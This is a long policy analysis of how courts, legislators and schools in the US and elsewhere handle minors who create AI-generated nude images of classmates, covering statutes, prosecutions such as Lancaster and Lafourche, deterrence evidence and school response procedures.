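The evidence against registering juveniles as sex offenders applies almost unchanged to those who make AI nudes, because registration burdens a boy equally whether he photographed somebody or used software. Nearly all of that evidence, however, concerns offences committed in person.

The moral case for sparing a boy who made a fake is weaker than it was for A.H. in Florida, who had harmed nobody. But a boy who deserves punishment does not necessarily deserve decades on a sex offender register. He could also face more charges than most teenagers prosecuted for sexting did, because prosecutors can often bring a separate charge for each picture or each victim. A 14-year-old who uploads a class photograph out of curiosity could face more charges than a boy who deliberately sent his ex-girlfriend's picture to the whole school.

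### A new scale of seriousness

Sexting prosecutions showed that the law has to distinguish between teenagers who have done very different things, and this applies just as strongly to AI-made nudes. Colorado's scale of penalties would have to change to do this, because one way a minor can receive the highest penalty is by posting pictures of three or more people. When legislators chose that threshold, a boy had to obtain pictures of three girls to reach it, but with a nudify tool he can reach it in a few minutes.

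The number of victims should still count, since each is harmed, but what the boy did with the pictures matters more. Someone who made one and deleted it belongs at the bottom of the scale, and someone who showed it to a friend a little higher. Sending it round the school is much worse, particularly if he passed it off as real, and using it to threaten a girl is worse still. His age and motive also matter. The 14-year-old who wanted revenge on his bullies did something seriously wrong, but the best response would also deal with the bullying.

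## What happens when minors are prosecuted for AI-made nudes?

By March 2026, 46 American states had laws on deepfakes and legislators in the other four had introduced bills, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). Many states extended their child pornography statutes to AI-made pictures. These laws were quick to draft, but they carried over penalties that legislators had written for adult abusers.

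Mithani (2025), in *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block*, found that few of these laws directly addressed the fact that offenders are often minors. The law professor Rebecca Delfino told Mithani that prosecutors and judges would probably take a teenager's age into account anyway, as they do for other crimes. The sexting cases show how much the outcome can then depend on which county the teenager lives in.

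### Laws that considered young offenders

South Carolina's 2025 law on AI-made abuse material sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling. Massachusetts directs adolescents who break its deepfake law to an education programme on sexting and its effects. A May 2025 Florida law makes harassing somebody with an intimate picture a misdemeanour the first time and a felony the second, while sharing one for profit is always a felony. Florida's penalties depend on motive and record, not age, so adult first offenders benefit as much as minors.

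Colorado already had a separate set of offences for minors. Since August 2024, its definition of an explicit image has covered "real or simulated" nudity, so a boy who spreads an AI-made nude of a classmate can face a misdemeanour instead of the felony. But the Colorado Revised Statutes section *Posting, possession, or exchange of a private image by a juvenile* (2024) does not list making a picture as an offence. Legislators wrote the 72-hour rule on deleting pictures for teenagers who receive a leaked one, but its wording also seems to cover a boy who makes a fake and deletes it the next day. It is less clear what protects him from the felony law on making such pictures, because the 2017 act shields minors whose conduct amounts to one of the lesser offences.

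### Louisiana's five-year minimum

Of the statutes reporters have singled out, Louisiana's is the harshest. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other, and laws aren't keeping up* describes a minimum five-year jail sentence "no matter the age of the perpetrator". But under the text reproduced in WomensLaw's *Unlawful deepfakes*, anyone who knowingly makes or possesses a deepfake of a minor engaged in sexual conduct faces five to 20 years at hard labour, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Distributing one carries 10 to 30 years, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. A judge can therefore impose a fine alone, and the minimum applies only if the judge chooses prison.

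The statute has no exception for young offenders, but Louisiana normally sends those under 17 to juvenile court, where adult prison terms do not apply. Since 2024 the state has prosecuted 17-year-olds as adults. They are therefore the minors most exposed to the five-year minimum, which they could face over a fake of a classmate their own age. North Carolina had a similar mismatch when it charged the Fayetteville couple.

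Louisiana detectives have not always used the harsh law. In August 2025, boys at a middle school in Lafourche Parish shared AI-made nudes of eight girls and two adults. Three weeks later, detectives charged one boy with ten counts of unlawful dissemination (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation*, 2025). For an adult, this lesser offence carries a maximum of six months in jail. A second boy faced the same charges in December. No outcome appears to be public for either boy.

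The case prompted legislators to rewrite the law, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar's summary, *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 782* (2026), in force since 1 August, raises the maximum sentence for spreading an AI-made nude of someone under 17 from six months to five years. At least one year of the sentence must be served without parole or probation. The act also creates a possession offence with the same penalty. Only the state's Children's Code applies to offenders under 14.

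The law treats 14- to 16-year-olds oddly. Anyone under 17 who possesses, sells or maliciously spreads such a picture to coerce, harass or intimidate somebody comes under the state's sexting law, where again only the Children's Code applies. A 15-year-old who keeps a fake of a classmate out of curiosity has no such intent, so the possession felony fits his conduct better. Juvenile court would normally hear both cases, but the statute guarantees juvenile treatment only to the teenager who meant to coerce, harass or intimidate.

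Senators proposed amendments that would have varied the outcomes for the deepfake and possession offences by the offender's age and conduct, but negotiators rejected them, according to the Louisiana Legislature's conference report. However, the same year's session produced the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 134* (2026), which exempts people under 17 from the general offence on child sexual abuse material in some circumstances.

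### The federal offence

In May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them. If the person shown is a minor, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant published the picture knowingly and intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse somebody sexually. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and there is no minimum. Threatening to publish a fake of a minor carries up to 30 months.

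This suits school cases much better than the ordinary federal distribution offence, which carries a five-year minimum sentence. Nudity is enough, so a prosecutor need not prove that a picture is "lascivious". The offence also covers a boy who only threatens to post a picture, which Colorado's posting offence does not. It exempts people who publish pictures of themselves, as S.K. did in Maryland, and people who pass a picture on in good faith to report it. The act does not criminalise making a fake and keeping it private.

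The act has no special rule for young offenders, but federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles, so state law will matter far more for most teenagers. Before charging a juvenile, federal prosecutors are generally required by another law to certify that there is a good reason not to leave the case to a state, such as the state's courts being unable or unwilling to take it.

### Lancaster and Almendralejo

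The best-documented prosecution involved Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania. In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys combined photographs of girls from yearbooks, social media and video chats with sexual images of adults. They admitted making about 350 pictures of at least 59 girls under 18. Forty-eight of the girls attended the school and the others were acquaintances, according to News From The States. Detectives have not identified everyone in the pictures.

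In December 2024 the county district attorney announced 59 counts of sexual abuse of children against each boy, along with possession charges (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse*, 2024). The state attorney general's office then took over the case. On 12 March 2026 the boys admitted 59 felony counts of manufacturing abuse material, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies*, 2026).

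Judge Leonard Brown sentenced them two weeks later, nearly 16 months after the charges. Each boy received six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and may not contact the victims. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), each must also pay $12,000 in restitution. If they stay out of trouble, the court can erase the case after two years. Brown told them that adults would probably go to state prison.

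For comparison, the two Ohio 15-year-olds who pleaded guilty in a 2009 sexting case each got 100 hours of community service. Courts in different states decided the two cases, so the comparison proves little about either court. Still, it is hard to defend a system in which a teenager can get more hours of service for sexting than for making 350 fakes of 59 girls.

No judge decided whether the Lancaster charges were legally sound, because the boys admitted them. Heidi Freese, a lawyer for one of the boys, said that the "very interesting, underlying legal issues" would have to wait for another case. One was probably whether the older child pornography statute covered the pictures, since Pennsylvania did not add AI-made images to it until late 2024. The Lancaster boys had done far more harm than the teenagers in Tunkhannock, but the Tunkhannock families who signed up to Skumanick's programme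 also agreed to a penalty before any court had examined the pictures.

A Spanish juvenile court reached a similar result in less time. In September 2023, families in the town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had been circulating AI-made nudes of more than 20 girls. By July 2024 the court had found 15 schoolchildren responsible for 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of offending against the girls' moral integrity. Each got a year's probation and had to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. Spain does not prosecute children under 14, so younger boys went to child-protection services.

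Neither court locked anyone up. These are the only two cases here with a known result, and both were unusually large and well publicised, so they may not show what happens to a boy with one or two victims.

### Cases with no known outcome

In December 2023, police in Miami-Dade County, Florida, arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, for allegedly making and sharing AI-generated nudes of classmates aged 12 and 13. They were among the first American minors to face charges over such images. The charge, under a 2022 state law on altered sexual images, was a third-degree felony, which carries up to five years in prison for an adult. The outcome does not seem to be public.

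In April 2024, Illinois prosecutors charged two minors over AI-generated fake photos of students at one high school. One faced 17 counts of child pornography and the other at least 13, according to Shaw Local's *2 minors arrested and charged in AI-generated fake photos* (2024). Deputies in Fremont County, Iowa, arrested three teenagers aged 15 and 16 on charges of harassment and sexual exploitation of a minor and placed them in juvenile detention, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Teens suspected of using AI-generated images to exploit classmates*. No outcomes appear to be public.

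The table shows five cases from 2026, all of them accusations and not findings.

| Place | Accused | People shown | Charges | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonton, Canada | Two boys aged 14 | Girls at one school, number not given | Making and possessing child sexual exploitation material, and voyeurism | Charged by mid-June, under three months after a teacher's report |
| Knightdale, North Carolina | One teenage boy | Number unclear | Several counts of sexual exploitation of a minor | Secured custody order on 18 June |
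| Henderson, Kentucky | One middle school student | Two minors | Several, including distribution of explicit images | In juvenile detention in September |
| Parker County, Texas | One 16-year-old | Younger children, number not given | Three felony allegations | Charged by mid-October |
| Union County, North Carolina | Two boys | Girls aged 13 and 14 | Second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor | Juvenile court hearing due in late November |

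In Edmonton, police say the suspects photographed some of the girls without their consent, which explains the voyeurism charge. The Winnipeg Free Press article *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school* (2026) also reports that a Calgary high school student has faced a charge since December 2025 over a similar incident.

The Knightdale case shows that a felony definition can leave out some of the people affected. One mother told the local television station WRAL that the suspect had altered a picture of her daughter, but not in a way that led to a charge (Littlehales, 2026, in *Parents*). In Union County, the boys allegedly used a photograph from the end of the girls' softball season, according to *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters*, published by the small local site Focal News. A police officer at the school filed the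 charges.

The reports give few details about the other two cases. *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images* (Adams, 2026) reports that Kentucky officers found the pictures on a digital device after someone told them a student was showing the pictures to others. In the Texas case, *Parker County 16-year-old charged with using AI* (Marocco, 2026) reports felony charges, and WBAP's *Parker County Teen Accused Of Using AI To Create Nude Images* (2026) reports three such charges.

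The district attorney's office in Marshall County, Alabama, spoke publicly in October 2026 about the number of recent claims that students had made AI nudes of their peers (Matteson, *Marshall County DA speaks out on students using AI*). No charges appear to have been announced there.

In several of these cases, the number of charges seems to match the number of people shown. The Lancaster boys faced 59 counts for 59 girls, and the Lafourche boys faced ten counts for ten people. Charging one count per victim recognizes that each girl was wronged separately. But the number of counts doesn't show whether a boy ran a class photograph through an AI tool in one afternoon or kept making pictures for months, and that difference is a much better guide to how dangerous he is.

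### South Korea's mass enforcement

South Korea has pursued teenagers over AI-made nudes on a far larger scale. In August 2024, students and journalists exposed networks of chat rooms, often organized by school or university, where people traded sexual deepfakes of girls and women. Police began a crackdown at the end of the month. That autumn, legislators raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes from five to seven years and made it a crime to possess or watch them.

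South Korean police identified 682 suspects in deepfake sex crimes in 2024, of whom 548 were teenagers. About 100 were aged 10 to 13, too young for criminal punishment, though a family court can still order supervision or education for them. In the 12 months to October 2025, police identified about 900 teenage suspects, or about one in 5,000 of the roughly 4.7 million South Koreans aged 10 to 19. That is about 20 times the American arrest rate for sexting in 2008 and 2009, based on the earlier estimate of 300 arrests a year among 33 million 10- to 17-year-olds. The comparison is inexact because Korean suspects were not necessarily taken into custody, and some made fakes of pop stars instead of classmates.

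If punishing teenagers on this scale deterred others, the number of cases should have fallen.

| Period | Cases police recorded | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 15 |
| January to July 2024 | 297 | 42 |
| August to December 2024 | 905 | 181 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 129 |

The last two periods overlap by two months. The monthly average fell by nearly 30 per cent after the peak, but it was still about three times as high as before the crackdown. Some of the increase must reflect victims who checked the chat rooms and came forward because police were finally taking the problem seriously. Possession and viewing also became crimes during these months, which gave police more offences to record. The figures therefore don't show whether teenagers made fewer pictures.

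A well-publicised crackdown did not quickly end the problem, and ignorance of the law cannot explain much of what remained. In an education ministry survey in late 2024, about 89 per cent of secondary school students recognised AI-made nudes as a crime, but more than half thought that people made them as a joke. Threats have little effect on someone who doesn't see what he is doing as the crime he has heard about. A repeated anonymous survey that asked students whether they had made a fake would measure deterrence better than police records.

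### Deterrence in the American cases

Mary Anne Franks is a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image-based abuse. She told Mithani that the group supports criminal penalties partly because of a survey it ran in 2017, in which people who had shared intimate pictures without consent named the threat of jail as one of the strongest deterrents. The survey has the same weakness as the Drexel students' answers about sexting. It also predates nudify tools and mostly concerns adults.

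The chance of being caught probably matters more than the sentence, and it varies with how a boy shares the picture. The Parker County case began when TikTok reported material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to police, according to CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). A teenager who posts a fake on a large platform that scans for abuse material risks discovery even if no victim complains. The Lafourche boys allegedly used Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after people view them. The school's deputy searched social media on the first day and found nothing.

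The speed of prosecution varied just as much. In Lafourche, the first charge came after three weeks, soon enough for classmates to connect it easily to what the boy had done. The Lancaster boys were 14 when they made the pictures and 16 when a judge sentenced them, so their case would have given boys their age at other schools little reason to think that punishment came quickly.

### What the victims gained

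Criminal investigation helped some victims. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) report in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy* that the Lafourche principal doubted any pictures existed, but the later investigation confirmed that the girls were telling the truth. The school had expelled one of them for hitting a boy on the bus, and she needed therapy for depression and anxiety. The sheriff's office decided not to charge her, so at least in this respect, police recognised who the victims were better than the school had.

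In Lancaster, Brown opened the hearing to the public, and more than 100 students and parents attended. Girls described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating and fear that the pictures would resurface. One recalled that a defendant had offered "fake empathy" when girls confided in him, before anyone knew he was involved. The hearing let the girls say this in front of him and a judge, but one young woman said it was painful to bring the feelings up "again and again". The girls had already had to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives.

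The restitution, two payments of $12,000, is for counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. It comes to only about $400 for each of the 59 girls, enough for a few sessions with a therapist. One victim said she had needed trauma therapy just to walk around her own neighbourhood.

Brown noted that neither boy had apologised. Prosecution makes an apology less likely because anything a defendant says may be used against him. A lawyer for at least ten of the victims had also said he would sue the school and anyone else responsible, so the boys had reason to keep quiet. A restorative meeting might have produced an apology, although few of the girls may have wanted one from somebody who had pretended to comfort them.

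No court order can assure victims that every copy is gone. In Union County, the school's police officer told the girls' mothers that one of the boys had deleted the picture from his phone, but they did not think this undid the harm. A prosecutor can at least have devices seized and searched to find out where a picture went. That information, which comes from the investigation rather than the sentence, is probably the most useful thing a criminal case can offer a victim.

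### What the accused lost

The known court punishments were mild. There is no sign that the Lancaster boys had to register as sex offenders, and Pennsylvania's supreme court had already struck down automatic lifetime registration for juveniles. The court can erase their case in March 2028 at the earliest, when they will be about 18. Until then, they will have a felony adjudication during the years when many of their classmates are applying to college.

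Minors may be treated more harshly before a court rules on their case than after. The student in Henderson and the three teenagers in Iowa went into juvenile detention when they had only been accused. North Carolina's secured custody order in the Knightdale case also allows officials to hold a juvenile before his hearing. Authorities may have had good reasons, such as a risk that the accused would contact victims or destroy evidence, and they rarely make these reasons public. But it would be strange if a student accused of making fakes of two children was locked up longer than boys who had admitted making fakes of 59.

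Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, an American child-protection group, warned Mithani that when charges depend on a prosecutor's choice, Black, Brown and LGBTQ teenagers are more likely to face them. The race of the accused is not public in most of these cases, so nobody can yet check whether this is happening. Laws that leave a prosecutor to choose between five years and nothing increase the risk.

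### When to charge and when to hold back

Hawthorne's other argument is the best reason to have a lesser offence available. She thinks a prosecutor who must choose between charges written for adults and no charge will usually decline to charge, and the boy then learns nothing. One officer interviewed for Pfefferkorn's Stanford research said his county attorney was reluctant to charge minors who spread nudes. Supporters of severe penalties might reply that the threat of a felony charge makes boys take diversion seriously. The Fayetteville plea deals suggest that it does, but also that frightened families will agree to almost anything.

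The case for charging a boy is strongest when he keeps making pictures for months, as the Lancaster boys did. He has had time to see what he is doing to the girls, and a teacher's warning would be too weak a response. Threats also justify a charge, even if he never posts anything, because a girl who believes him may send real pictures or money to stop him. Selling the pictures is another reason to charge him, because it shows planning and spreads them to people the school cannot reach. So is continuing after an adult has told him to stop. In these cases a court can do things a school cannot, such as ban contact outside school, order money for therapy and punish a breach of either order.

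A large number of victims strengthens the case for a charge mainly when it shows persistence. A boy who makes nudes of 59 girls over many months seems to have a habit, while one who alters a single class photograph of 20 girls may have made one terrible decision. Both have harmed everyone in the pictures and should be held accountable, but a juvenile judge should treat them differently.

Not pressing charges makes most sense for a 13-year-old boy who has made one or two pictures, shown them to a friend and admitted it when asked. In trials of juvenile diversion, formal processing did not reduce reoffending, and a case that lasts 16 months keeps both him and the victim waiting. Without a charge, police can still search his phone with a warrant or his family's consent, trace the copies and tell the victim what they found. He could start counselling or a class, and agree not to contact her,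 within weeks.

The victim's wishes should influence this decision but not control it. A girl may want to spare the boy because he is a friend or because she is afraid of his friends, and it is unfair to make her responsible for whether he is charged. If there are 59 victims, they will not all want the same thing. Prosecutors could ask each victim what she needs, explain what each option would involve, and then make the choice themselves.

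## What can schools do before and after an incident?

If a 13-year-old boy who made one or two fakes never goes to court, his school has to handle most of the aftermath. Schools often trigger sexting prosecutions by handing phones to the police. With AI-made nudes, families mostly complain that schools did too little or punished the wrong pupil.

### What schools were doing

Between June 2024 and February 2025, Stanford researchers Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu interviewed 52 people for the study behind Pfefferkorn's policy brief. They also used public records requests to obtain documents about incidents at five schools in four districts across California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington.

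They concluded that most schools taught pupils nothing about nudify tools and often covered online exploitation only after something had happened. Teachers generally had no training in handling an incident, and schools tended to have no plan for one. Some schools told the authorities late or not at all, partly because the law was unclear and staff did not know it well. Some interviewees also suspected schools of wanting to keep the matter quiet. Schools could also be slow to follow up a tip, or more interested in punishing the boy than in looking after the girls.

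The interviewees disagreed on the right punishment. Several doubted that criminal charges suited children and suggested counselling, education or a change of school. Others wanted prosecution and rejected the idea that these were just children making bad decisions.

Most of the interviewees were trainers, charity workers, technology company staff, academics or police officers rather than school staff. Only one was a teacher, and the researchers could not interview any school leaders. They also found the five schools through news reports, which are more likely to cover an incident that a school has mishandled. The study is good evidence of how a school's response can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens.

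For *Hand in hand*, the Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed nationally representative samples of 806 teachers and 1,030 high school students in the summer of 2025. Only 21 per cent of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on AI-made nudes with them. The table shows what schools had covered.

| Topic | Teachers whose training covered it | Students whose school covered it |
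|---|---|---|
| How the school punishes a student who shares a fake | 10% | 15% |
| Whom to tell at school | 10% | 11% |
| How to protect the privacy of the student shown | 9% | Not listed |
| How a fake harms the person shown | Not listed | 12% |

Forty per cent of students had received some kind of guidance, but only about one in nine had learned whom to tell. More recently, an Education Week survey found that many educators still knew little about the risk, as Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*.

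### What the law requires of American schools

In most states, school staff must report suspected child sexual abuse to the police or child welfare services. Pfefferkorn explains why this duty may not cover AI-made nudes. The legal definition of sexual abuse includes using a child to produce abuse images, but a boy who alters a classmate's photograph does not involve her in making the picture. Some states' reporting laws also focus on harm by parents and other carers rather than by classmates.

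Thirteen students and 18 parents are suing Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania. They allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 that a student was making AI nudes of classmates. They say that it neither reported the tip nor investigated it properly, and that the picture-making continued until at least May 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). The school has argued that it fulfilled its legal duties, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). If the allegations are true, reporting the tip when it arrived might have spared many of the 59 girls.

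A school that is unsure can report anyway, because state laws generally protect people who report in good faith. Unlike in sexting cases, a report is unlikely to lead to charges against the girl in the picture, though it may bring a 13-year-old boy to police attention over a single picture. That seems acceptable, because the police are much better able than a school to find out where the picture went, and a report does not oblige a prosecutor to charge the boy. States could remove the uncertainty by naming AI-made nudes in their reporting laws, as Pfefferkorn recommends.

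Title IX, a 1972 federal law, forbids sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held that this can include a school's failure to deal with sexual harassment by other students. To win damages, a victim must show that the school knew about the harassment, that its response was clearly unreasonable, and that the harassment was so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it deprived her of access to education. Fake nudes that circulate among a girl's classmates could plausibly meet the last requirement within days.

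Under federal rules from 2020, which a court decision brought back into force in January 2025, a school must offer the victim support as soon as any employee knows of an allegation that meets the rules' definition of sexual harassment. The support can be counselling, extra time for coursework or a change of timetable, and the victim can get it without filing a formal complaint. The school may not punish the accused pupil for sexual harassment until it has investigated a formal complaint and let him respond.

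Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out in 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* that handing a student over to the police does not release a school from its duties under Title IX. Title IX generally does not cover private schools that take no federal money, so their students have to rely mainly on state law.

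In October 2026, two young women sued a Utah school district over how it handled their reports that boys had shared real and fake nude pictures of them. They allege that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). If a court accepts their account, that remark would be strong evidence that the response was unreasonable.

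Almost every state also requires schools to have a policy on bullying. Illinois has told its schools to treat AI deepfakes as cyberbullying in their policies by July 2026. In *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026), one principal, Daniel Krause, said that naming deepfakes would prevent arguments that the rules did not apply, while another thought her school's existing wording already covered them. Krause's approach seems safer, because the parents of a boy accused of making a deepfake may well hire a lawyer. They might also argue that the school cannot punish him because he made the picture at home. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court limited schools' power over off-campus speech, but gave serious bullying of particular people as an example of what schools may still act on.

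Student privacy law generally bars federally funded schools from disclosing a pupil's disciplinary record without his parents' consent. A victim's family may therefore never learn how the school disciplined the boy and assume it did nothing. But the US Education Department has long allowed schools to tell a harassment victim about a penalty that directly concerns her, such as an order to stay away from her, so schools that refuse to say anything are withholding more than they have to.

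Schools in England have more precise instructions. Each must have a designated safeguarding lead, a senior staff member responsible for child protection. The UK Council for Internet Safety, a forum of government, companies and charities, advises staff to take any incident involving a nude picture of a pupil straight to the lead. Staff should not view, copy or save the picture, or ask a child to send it to them. The lead then meets the relevant staff, talks to the pupils and brings in parents early unless that would put a child at risk. The lead must refer the case to the police or social services at once if, for example, an adult is involved, there are signs of coercion, or a pupil is under 13 and the picture shows sexual activity. English law treats a realistic fake like a photograph, so schools can follow the same steps for an AI-made nude.

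### A day at a Louisiana middle school

The first case under Louisiana's deepfake law began at about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, when a 13-year-old girl went with two friends to the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Lafourche Parish. She had come to support them and did not yet know there were pictures of her too. Hollingsworth and Brook reconstructed the day from police records and a recording of her disciplinary hearing.

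The girls had heard about the pictures from boys but had not seen them. They accused a classmate and two students from other schools. Nobody admitted anything, and the sheriff's deputy at the school searched social media without success. More girls came forward. In the afternoon the 13-year-old asked to call her father, but by her account staff refused. She texted her sister, "It's not getting handled."

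She then boarded the school bus and saw the accused boy showing the pictures to a friend. A photograph taken on the bus supports her account, and the superintendent said a video showed at least half a dozen students passing the images round. She slapped the boy, struck him again and asked why she was the only one hitting him. Two classmates joined in, and she climbed over a seat, punched him and stamped on him.

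The district moved to expel her for 89 school days and sent her to an alternative school. At the hearing, her lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the boy's phone and why the boy was on the same bus. The principal, Danielle Coriell, replied that "kids lie a lot". The school board took seven weeks to hear her appeal. By then the girl had missed schoolwork while depressed, so the district wanted to keep her out for another 12 weeks. The board let her return on 7 November, but put her on probation and barred her from sports and dances until the end of January.

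The superintendent, Jarod Martin, called the published accounts one-sided and said staff had followed every protocol. The district told CBS News that it began investigating immediately. The family plans a federal lawsuit, but the same-day investigation will make it harder to show that the school's response was clearly unreasonable. Their best evidence is probably that staff let the boy ride the bus with girls who had accused him that morning.

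The attack was violent, and a school cannot ignore it. Martin was right to tell the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". But the principal concluded from the lack of pictures that none existed, even though the girls had said the boys were using an app that deletes them. The school knew she was being mocked and left her to face it all day. A short suspension with counselling would have dealt with the fight. Instead, she spent more than ten weeks out of school, and her lawyer knew of no school discipline for the boy.

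### The first days after a report

A school's first job is to look after the girl who reports the picture. Someone should tell her that she is not in trouble, call her parents and give her one adult to go to. In *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026), Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that even the first reaction to a report can affect how a student recovers. At one Illinois high school, an associate principal is responsible for acting on these reports quickly. 404 Media reported that administrators at another American school chose a staff member who was shown in a fake to lead the investigation, which was unfair to the staff member and to the pupils.

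A nudify tool can produce many pictures, so the school may have to inform girls who do not know they are in them. It should tell each family privately, before the girls hear about it from other students. Parents should be free to sit in on any interview, and should know that officers who search a girl's phone may find other private pictures on it.

Staff also need to preserve evidence without looking at the pictures. Krause tells his teachers to report an image without viewing it. In 2008, a Virginia assistant principal, Ting-Yi Oei, had a student send him a picture while he was investigating sexting at his school. Prosecutors charged him with possessing child pornography, and a judge dismissed the charge the next year. Staff can instead write down who saw the picture, when, on which app and from which account. In Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem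 for Schools* (2025), Laura Tierney, who helps schools write their policies, advises pupils to record who is spreading an image but not to download it.

If a particular boy is under suspicion, the school can take his phone and keep it, without looking through it, until the police arrive. Police generally need consent or a warrant to search a phone, so the Lafourche deputy could not simply have searched the boy's phone. He could, however, have asked the boy's parents for permission that morning.

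The school should report directly to the police or child welfare services on the same day. In the case where a staff member led the inquiry, the fakes showed around seven girls, and the police learned of them from three parents instead of the school. A girl or her parents can also ask a platform to take a picture down, and federal law requires the platform to do so within 48 hours of a valid request. Many families will not know this, so a counsellor can help them find the form.

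The school should not wait for the investigation to finish before separating the pupils. It can change the boy's seat, move him to another class or have his parents collect him instead of putting him on the bus, and none of these is a punishment. The girl should not have to move unless she wants to.

Moving the accused boy may not be enough to protect the girls, because his friends are still at school. At Radnor High School in Pennsylvania, a boy allegedly used an app to make sexual images of five classmates. He stayed away the next morning, but the girls and his friends came in. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that one girl texted her mother to say the boys were defending him and falsely claiming to have seen nothing. Although the district had had policies on bullying, harassment and sexual violence for years, parents say it failed the girls. Staff needed to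 watch his friends too, and to tell them they could be punished for passing the pictures on.

Discipline comes last because the school first needs to know who made the pictures, who shared them and who only received them. In the 2025 survey, 37 teachers knew what had happened to a student caught sharing a fake. Of these, 39 per cent reported counselling and 59 per cent reported a severe consequence, meaning expulsion, a suspension of at least three days or a report to the police. The share reporting a severe consequence was 71 per cent a year earlier, but the margin of error for 37 teachers is about 16 points either way, so schools may not have become more lenient.

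Students tend to be harsher than parents. In 2024, 42 per cent of students thought jail was not too severe for sharing a fake, while only 17 per cent of parents supported calling the police after a first offence. A school has to choose a response in between, and what the boy did is a better guide than either group's opinion. A few days' suspension makes sense for a boy who showed a fake to his friends. Expulsion makes more sense for one who kept making them after a warning, though expelling him moves the problem to his next school unless somebody there knows about it and he gets help.

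Most suspended boys come back, so schools need to plan for that too. Jeff Wardle, an Illinois principal, has held "reentry meetings" in which a suspended student and the student he hurt talk before they share a classroom again. The girl must be free to refuse. Once she has filed a formal complaint under Title IX, the 2020 rules let a school use mediation only if both sides agree in writing. If she refuses, the school still has to tell her when he will return and where he will be.

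### Lessons before an incident

No trial seems to have compared sexting lessons that teach only abstinence with the kind Hasinoff favours, which also teaches teenagers how to reduce the risk. The nearest evidence is a 2007 study of sex education for the US government, in which researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 young people to one of four abstinence programmes or to the usual services. Several years later, about half of each group had still not had sex, so the programmes made no detectable difference. Teenagers may respond differently to warnings about sexting, but schools have little reason to expect that simply telling them not to do it will work.

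The dispute matters much less for AI-made nudes. There is no safer way to make a fake nude of a classmate without her consent, so a boy who might do it should be taught not to. His classmates need to know what to do when a picture appears.

In the 2025 survey, 80 per cent of students thought criminal penalties would be effective at stopping others from sharing fakes, 77 per cent thought expulsion would be, 75 per cent telling the student's parents, and 65 per cent schoolwide discussions of the harm to victims. These are guesses about other people, but telling parents scored almost as high as criminal penalties, which fits Hinduja and Patchin's findings on bullying. It also costs far less and leaves no record.

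Better evidence supports programmes for bystanders, the pupils who see abuse and could interrupt or report it. Ann Coker and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 26 Kentucky high schools to a programme that trained students to step in or to a comparison group. By the third and fourth years, students in the programme schools reported committing about a fifth less sexual violence. In an experiment in 30 New York middle schools, published in 2013, building-wide measures reduced sexual harassment and violence, but classroom lessons alone did not. These measures included more staff where pupils felt unsafe and formal orders for one pupil to keep away from another.

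Neither study measured fake nudes, and teachers can't supervise a group chat the way they supervise a corridor. Still, these pictures usually do the most harm when other pupils look at them and pass them on. At least half a dozen students were sharing them on the Lafourche bus. Schools may find it easier to persuade some of these pupils to delete the picture and tell an adult than to persuade the boy not to make it, since the other pupils have less to gain from it.

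Some schools avoid the subject for fear of advertising the tools, which Pfefferkorn considers a real risk. In Thorn's surveys, 2 per cent of young people admitted making a fake nude of somebody else, which would be 20 pupils in a school of 1,000. If a lesson stopped a quarter of them, or five, but gave the idea to one in 200 of the other 980, it would create about five new offenders and the benefit would disappear. Nobody has measured either effect.

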